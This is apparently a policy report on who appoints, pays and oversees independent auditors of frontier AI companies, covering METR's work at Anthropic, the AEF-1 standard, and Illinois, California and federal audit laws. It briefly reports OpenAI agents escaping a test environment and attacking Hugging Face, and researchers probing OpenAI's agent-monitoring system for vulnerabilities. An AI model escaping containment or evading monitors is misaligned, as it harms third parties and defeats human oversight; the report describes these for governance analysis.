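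The most important case so far is METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

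Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. In a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

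Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks. Both reasons are plausible, but they justify the same redactions, so a reader can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit.

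This report is also weaker evidence of METR's independence than METR's criticism in May that a risk report didn't support its own conclusion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well be pleased to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast. The May criticism gave Anthropic no comparable benefit.

Two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, also examined how OpenAI's AI agents behaved during a July 2026 incident in which the agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's published findings covered the agents' reasoning and the messages they exchanged, which no one could have studied from public information.

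The investigation shows that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders publish embarrassing findings about its systems. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. When a tester finds a problem before a model's release, there may be no victim with records of its own, and the company has much more control over what others learn.

### Evaluators inside the companies

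On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to doing this immediately and named METR as a suitable evaluator. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement.

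In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

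These terms are much better than those for the November report, which came from a separate investigation that had begun earlier. But they might not have prevented Anthropic from redacting the evidence it did, because an explanation of why its research is speeding up might include a good deal about how it builds its models.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, set out five conditions in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026). METR's position at Anthropic meets some of them.

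| The Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and does not pay for particular findings | Largely met, although social ties remain |
| Several evaluators bring different views and expertise | Not met at the highest level of access, which only METR has |
| Evaluators publish their methods and findings, with limited redaction | Largely met, and METR can dispute redactions |
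| The company can't retaliate, and the evaluator's funding is secure | METR's money comes from elsewhere, but Anthropic could still end its access |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Roughly met |

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Gyges argues that METR has no authority at Anthropic that the company can't take away. He wrote this before the October terms were known, but a right to publish doesn't stop a company from asking a tester to leave. Amodei compared his proposal to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

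*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer can also undermine an assessment by controlling the evaluators' notes and records, a practical concern for evaluators working on the company's laptops. It suggests replacing evaluators from time to time so they don't become too sympathetic to the developer. With only six people inside Anthropic, and METR struggling to hire enough researchers, that would be hard to do quickly.

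Most evaluators have less independence than METR. At the lowest level of Anthropic's three-level system, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. If a company commissioned ten reviews, three of them critical, and blocked two of the critical ones, readers would see one critical review out of eight, even if every reviewer had been honest.

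At OpenAI, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR reported in October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI announced the first phase of its own embedded assessments in November, with Goodfire among the assessors.

Better access doesn't guarantee useful results, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Independence can't solve the problem that Alex Mallen of Redwood described to NPR, which is that it is very difficult to ensure test results reveal much about a model outside the particular settings of the test.

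### AEF-1, provision by provision

The Forum had already published a formal standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. It comes with a checklist for evaluators, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early users. People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing to AEF-1. He then wrote a second essay about its loopholes.

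Provision 2.2 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, financially or organisationally. Bak-Coleman objects that it doesn't mention competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking this provision, although another provision would make the evaluator disclose any shares OpenAI held. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. The Forum could add a ban on control by competitors without making evaluation any harder.

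Provision 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's figures on its donors come from such a policy. The provision evidently leaves evaluators a lot of freedom, since the standard is used both by METR, which refuses donations from AI company employees, and by Transluce, which gets more than a third of its revenue from them.

Provision 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. For one item on the checklist, they must state whether any of the staff involved "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. This item doesn't cover staff who recently left the company or are about to join it.

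Bak-Coleman gives three examples of evaluators with ties to AI companies. One of the evaluators on METR's November report was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which evaluated OpenAI, but the checklist didn't show his previous job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to the safety document for its GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model, though on mental health rather than persuasion.

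The Forum has a partial defence, because a job offer is a potential conflict under any ordinary reading of 2.4, whether or not the checklist mentions it. METR also disclosed the job talks itself, and Bak-Coleman's source for them is its disclosures page. But evaluators shouldn't have to guess which past jobs count. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily include the same request.

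Excluding everyone who has recently worked at an AI company would leave few people with the necessary skills, but there is little excuse for letting someone assess a company while negotiating a job offer from it.

The standard also covers shares held by an evaluator's spouse or dependants. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has given his shares to his sister, and says no question on the checklist would reveal this. His example is far-fetched, but friends and former colleagues are common in such a small field, and METR's note about social ties suggests they are the more realistic worry.

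Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's policy addresses this for donors who work at those companies, but outside investors can also donate to evaluators. Requiring evaluators to name their large donors and those donors' known holdings in AI companies would largely solve the problem.

He also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the hope of future access, which might lead an evaluator to soften its report. He is right, and a better checklist wouldn't help, because every evaluator wants to be invited back and so none has a special conflict to declare. The researchers in the Gujarat experiment removed a similar temptation by assigning auditors at random, but a voluntary association of evaluators has no power to do that.

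### What "Frontier AI Auditing" asks for

In January 2026, a month after AEF-1 appeared, Brundage and colleagues proposed stricter rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would have to disclose all relevant financial relationships, and people who move between AI companies and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

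A cooling-off period would deal with the worst of Bak-Coleman's examples. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, is one of the paper's many co-authors. The paper notes that co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, but people close to the Forum evidently knew about the problem well before Bak-Coleman's essay.

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

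- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and looks at the company's risks as a whole.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

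They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally possible yet. METR's embedded team at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because it can look at the company's practices and talk to its staff. But if AAL-4 isn't possible yet, even that team can't rule out that a determined company is hiding something from it, as the French implant manufacturer hid its silicone.

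Most current assessments are also limited to public information and publicly available products. Companies that give deeper access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Results can go out of date within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding so that it lapses automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

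They would also set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. This would fix a weakness of AEF-1, which relies on evaluators to fill in their own checklists honestly.

### Testers also write rules for themselves

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. It helped create AEF-1, the standard that readers use to judge its independence, so it is in much the same position as an AI company that helps write safety criteria. The weakest part of AEF-1 is its question about employment, which leaves out past jobs even though many evaluators used to work for AI companies. Outsiders might have been quicker to ask about those jobs, though this doesn't prove that anyone left them out on purpose.

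*Frontier AI Auditing* has a similar difficulty because some of its co-authors work for METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could all gain work or influence if audits became routine. Their experience makes the proposals more realistic, but their employers' stake is a reason to have other people check them.

Companies and governments also write guidance for testers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when an assessment is appropriate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, has published its own guidance. The UK AI Security Institute describes this guidance as support for the growing number of third-party evaluators.

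Evaluators have less influence over the criteria that apply to AI companies. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so METR may help shape requirements that it later tests against. But in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR mostly checks whether the evidence supports the claims Anthropic chose to make.

The November report shows that an outside evaluator can disagree with a company in public without obliging it to act on its policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, according to a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic wrote that threshold, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own account of where it stood.

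Some people have also held roles at several of these organisations. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. An insurer should want accurate tests, as the fire insurers did, but it may be less inclined to challenge a tester that one of its founders helps to run.

### Do government testers escape the problem?

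Taxpayers fund the British institute and CAISSI, the American testing centre formerly called CAISI, so neither needs fees from AI companies or donations from their employees. But CAISSI's $10 million a year is not much for testing the most advanced models; METR raised about seven times as much in six months.

Both institutes also depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. The American government can pressure a company in other ways, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic. But a small testing centre can't use those powers itself, and a company that dislikes its methods can cooperate less.

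Government testers are probably second parties under the ISO/IEC definitions. A speaker in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* also classes the UK AI Security Institute as a second party, along with OpenAI's network of outside testers, although the institute has published its thinking on how to run third-party evaluations. The speaker describes third-party evaluation as open to any user, journalist or hacker who finds a fault. METR tests internal models by invitation, so it might also be a second party under that definition.

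Governments also struggle to find experts without ties to the industry. CAISI lost a director because of ties to an AI company. Such removals protect the centre's reputation, but governments would lose many of the people who understand the models if they excluded everyone with such ties. The case also shows that government testers have to worry about politicians as well as companies, because officials can also remove a director for being too hard on a company the government likes.

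## Who would appoint and pay AI auditors under current laws and proposals?

Under the main American laws and agreements on AI auditing adopted so far, the company chooses and normally pays its own auditor. Illinois requires audits but has only brief rules on auditors' independence, while California has detailed independence rules but doesn't require any AI company to have an audit. Six companies have promised the White House to use independent auditors, without defining "independent". Some proposals would have an insurer, a common fund or a government body choose the auditor instead.

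### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

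The company writes most of the criteria. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The act lists ten subjects for the framework to cover, but the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and recommends better ways to ensure compliance. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are safe.

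A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which gives it a reason to promise less. It is much harder to catch a developer breaking a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise to run 50 tests before each release. The act partly offsets this by making companies publish a justification for any material change to their framework, so outsiders can at least see when a company weakens a promise.

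The act's two main rules on independence are that a developer may not hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party", and that payment may not depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest and, like AEF-1, doesn't stop a competitor from owning part of the auditor. Auditors who used to work for the developer, hope to work there next or sell it advice face no specific limits, and only have to disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how they manage them.

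Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may stop them from copying documents or taking notes. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with its own redactions, which it must explain. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, but the audit provisions give the state no right to demand one, so the officials enforcing the law may see only the redacted version.

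A company that dislikes a critical audit can hire a different auditor the following year. Illinois keeps no register of approved auditors, so the state can't strike off a lenient one. But each report must list the people who worked on it and be signed by the lead auditor, which would help outsiders notice a suspicious change of auditor.

### Who supported and opposed the Illinois law

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, according to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately answer a reporter's questions about the bill, according to an article reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

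Capitol Wolf reports that lawmakers amended the bill after recommendations and requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, an organisation called Secure AI, and Senate Republicans. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information. Neither Capitol Wolf nor the Daily Herald says who requested which change. Anthropic therefore probably helped write the rules for its own audits, but there is no evidence that it asked for the limits on copying and note-taking.

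Trade associations argued that nobody was qualified to do the audits. NetChoice (2026) called the requirement an "impossible compliance obligation" because it depended on a profession that did not yet exist. CCIA (2026), which represents communications and technology firms, asked the governor to veto the bill. The shortage of auditors is real, though both groups speak for an industry that would rather avoid the cost of audits. State senator John Curran complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then required auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Curran became a co-sponsor.

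The best reply to the trade associations' objection is that firms have little reason to train auditors until someone has to hire them. It is also weaker against the audit Illinois requires than against a full safety assessment, because auditors have long experience of checking whether an organisation follows its own procedures. They have no generally accepted method for deciding whether a frontier model is safe, but Illinois doesn't require them to decide that.

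New York considered a similar audit requirement for its frontier AI law. The NYU Stern Center reports that the state removed it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

### California regulates the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which checks controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under SB 813, auditors with proven expertise can ask the state to designate them as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that neither law requires a company to hire an auditor.

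The registration law has the more precise definition of independence. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not have any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count. The law adds three specific restrictions:

- Auditors may not evaluate their own work, such as a safety system they designed for the company.
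- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on its audit.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while employed by the company in the previous 12 months.

These rules cover past employment and discussions about future jobs, which the evaluators' own checklist, AEF-1, handles poorly. But they would probably not apply to METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, because METR was not checking compliance with California law.

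An earlier version of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from accepting a job at the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans this only during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job there days after signing the report. An auditor who plans to do so might well go easy on the company. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

SB 813 has a looser definition. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence" on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The company may pay the IVO at "reasonable market rates" if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The state still has to turn these principles into detailed requirements. The law gave it until January 2028, but Mondaq reports that an executive order Newsom issued nine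 days after signing the bill brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies.

### Who writes California's criteria?

An organisation applying to become an IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The state must also set up working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. As on other standards committees, competition between the companies protects better against standards that favour one of them than against standards that are too lenient on all of them. The law guarantees a place for company engineers but not for consumer groups, which the state consults "as appropriate".

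The audit goes to the company, and neither law requires anyone to publish it. IVOs must send the state a yearly report on their methods and relevant changes in their funding. The state can remove an auditor from the register, or end an IVO's designation, over a conflict of interest. This is a clear advantage over Illinois, because someone other than the client can punish a bad auditor. But the state first has to learn of the conflict, and it will often depend on complaints for that. AB 1405 protects auditors' employees who report misconduct.

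Companies might pay for a voluntary audit because it could help them in court. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it doesn't settle the case. This could lead more companies to seek audits, but it also gives them another reason to look for an auditor who will reach a favourable conclusion.

OpenAI supported both California bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

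The chief executive of BABL AI, which audits AI systems and could make money from AB 1405, testified in favour of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, telling a committee that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust", according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The final law has the state declare that registration isn't an endorsement, but it also requires auditors to print their registration number on their advertising, where a customer could easily mistake it for a mark of approval.

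Registration fees could also favour large firms. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If fees covered the full cost and 50 auditors registered (a hypothetical number), each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this much more easily than a small nonprofit.

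### What the companies promised the White House

The accord of 29 September 2026, which covers the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the wording quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), each company will work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are "operating as intended".

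"As intended" presumably means as the company intended, so the company again supplies the criteria. The six companies also agreed to meet and establish standards together. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and doesn't specify a single testing method. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. That could help if managers want to suppress a finding, but directors also have a duty to the company, and the accord doesn't commit anyone to publishing the report.

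The strongest criticism of the accord, from Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that it doesn't define independence, who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring qualified assessors, but the accord's wording supports her criticism.

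The companies could reply that the accord is only a short statement of principles and says it may make sense to turn these steps into law. They can also do more than it requires, as Anthropic did when it gave METR's researchers extensive access, but the promise is loose enough that a company could also do much less.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
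| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No, but the companies have promised one |
| Who writes the criteria? | Mostly the company, on subjects the state lists | The auditor, drawing on industry standards | The company |
| Who selects the auditor? | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | The company | Normally the company | Not stated, but presumably the company |
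| Who is sure to see the full report? | The company | The company | The board committee |
| Who can remove the auditor? | The company | The company, or the state by ending its registration or designation | The company |

### Private regulators with a government licence

Proposals for compulsory oversight of frontier AI often rely on private auditors licensed by governments. Under Gillian Hadfield's version, called "regulatory markets", governments would set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to pay one of these regulators for oversight. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom has turned it into model legislation. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes these proposals.

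Supporters argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies building them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private regulators would understand the technology better than legislators do, and that competition would push them to find better ways of testing it.

LawAI's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their regulator, so competition among regulators could also push them to be lenient. New York's car inspection garages are licensed by the state, but they still passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby.

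Under Hadfield's proposal, the government would hold the private regulators responsible for results and could withdraw their licences. This works well when bad results are common enough to count. If a careful regulator keeps the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 1 per cent and a lenient one lets it rise to 3 per cent, their chances of going five years without a disaster are 95 per cent and 86 per cent. The government would probably see no difference between them, even though the lenient one allowed three times the risk. It would need to repeat some of their tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

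A federal version, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House in July 2026 and is pending. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. The IVOs would report to federal overseers, so developers could no longer keep bad findings to themselves. The bill succeeds the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June that also had provisions on independent verification. If Congress requires audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, the Illinois law has a procedure for letting developers comply with the federal rules instead.

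LawAI reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them from liability. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. California's legislature passed a version of SB 813 that does not shield certified developers from lawsuits, although LawAI describes a version with that shield and says the bill failed.

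### Compulsory insurance

LawAI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, which would give insurers the same reason to want accurate tests as early fire insurers had. Developers would still pay through their premiums and could probably choose between insurers, but an insurer that won a customer by being lenient would have to pay any claims against that customer.

However, insurers have very little data on losses from frontier AI. The fire insurers faced a similar problem with electricity, but fires were frequent, so they soon learned from their claims. An AI disaster might happen once or never. Koivula and Tlaie add that, unlike most car accidents, AI risks could be global, which makes them much harder to insure.

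Another problem is that an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. In an invented example, a model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. A $3 million audit that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $25 million of expected harm but save the insurer only $500,000. The insurer could pass the cost of the audit on to the developer, but a rival insurer that skipped the audit could offer a cheaper policy. A government could require much higher limits, if insurers would offer them, or make the audit a condition of every policy.

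Insurance also depends on who is liable. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing another Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would free frontier developers from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill. A liability insurer has no reason to guard against a disaster for which its client can't be sued, so a law like this would undermine LawAI's proposal where the danger is greatest.

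Some insurance companies already help test AI. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, which represents American accountants, and AIUC, the underwriting company whose co-founder sits on METR's board. It combines a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The service may show that insurers can help develop tests for ordinary products, but it provides little evidence about whether they can price the risk of a catastrophe.

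### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Four such companies would give the fund $40 million to $200 million.

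An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve their methods and move each assessor to a different company after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

With the fund, companies would no longer pay their testers directly, but they could still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the initial money. They also want industry to help develop the qualifications and approved methods, so companies might still influence the criteria even if they no longer control the tester. And if contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes its assessor can stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie rely on the nonprofit's independence to prevent such pressure.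 A law that fixed the contributions would be a stronger safeguard.

The formula could also cause disputes, because a developer that rents its computing power might report much less capital spending than one that builds data centres, and so pay less even if its models were just as dangerous. Revenue or spending on computing would probably be a fairer basis.

Companies are also likely to object to showing secret details of their models to an auditor they didn't choose, particularly one that had just come from a competitor. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments. Illinois allows the simpler precaution of letting the auditor read sensitive material only on the company's premises. These measures protect secrets fairly well, but they can make it harder for the auditor to prove what it saw. The fund, not the company, should therefore decide which restrictions are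 reasonable.

### Testing by a public body

If a public body did the tests, the company would no longer choose its tester. OpenAI published a paper on public testing in June 2026. In September, it supported California's two bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, Xinhua reports. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how such requirements are designed, since it would have to meet them and a single national system could cost it less than many state ones.

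Public agencies struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, because AI companies want the same people and can pay far more. The yearly budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, is about the smallest amount that Koivula and Tlaie propose collecting from a single company. A public tester without enough experts might have to accept the company's explanation of an awkward result.

Congress could give the centre more money or charge developers a fee, as OSHA does with laboratories, that they couldn't withhold after a bad result. The government could also recheck only a sample of private audits. If ten developers each had one audit a year and the government rechecked one in five, it would recheck two a year. Even a small team could manage that, provided the law gave it the same access as the original auditor.

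Government testers don't necessarily publish their results, as the secrecy of the current federal review shows. A government might keep a bad result quiet to protect an important company. A law that created a government tester would therefore need to specify which findings the tester must publish and who could challenge a decision to withhold them.
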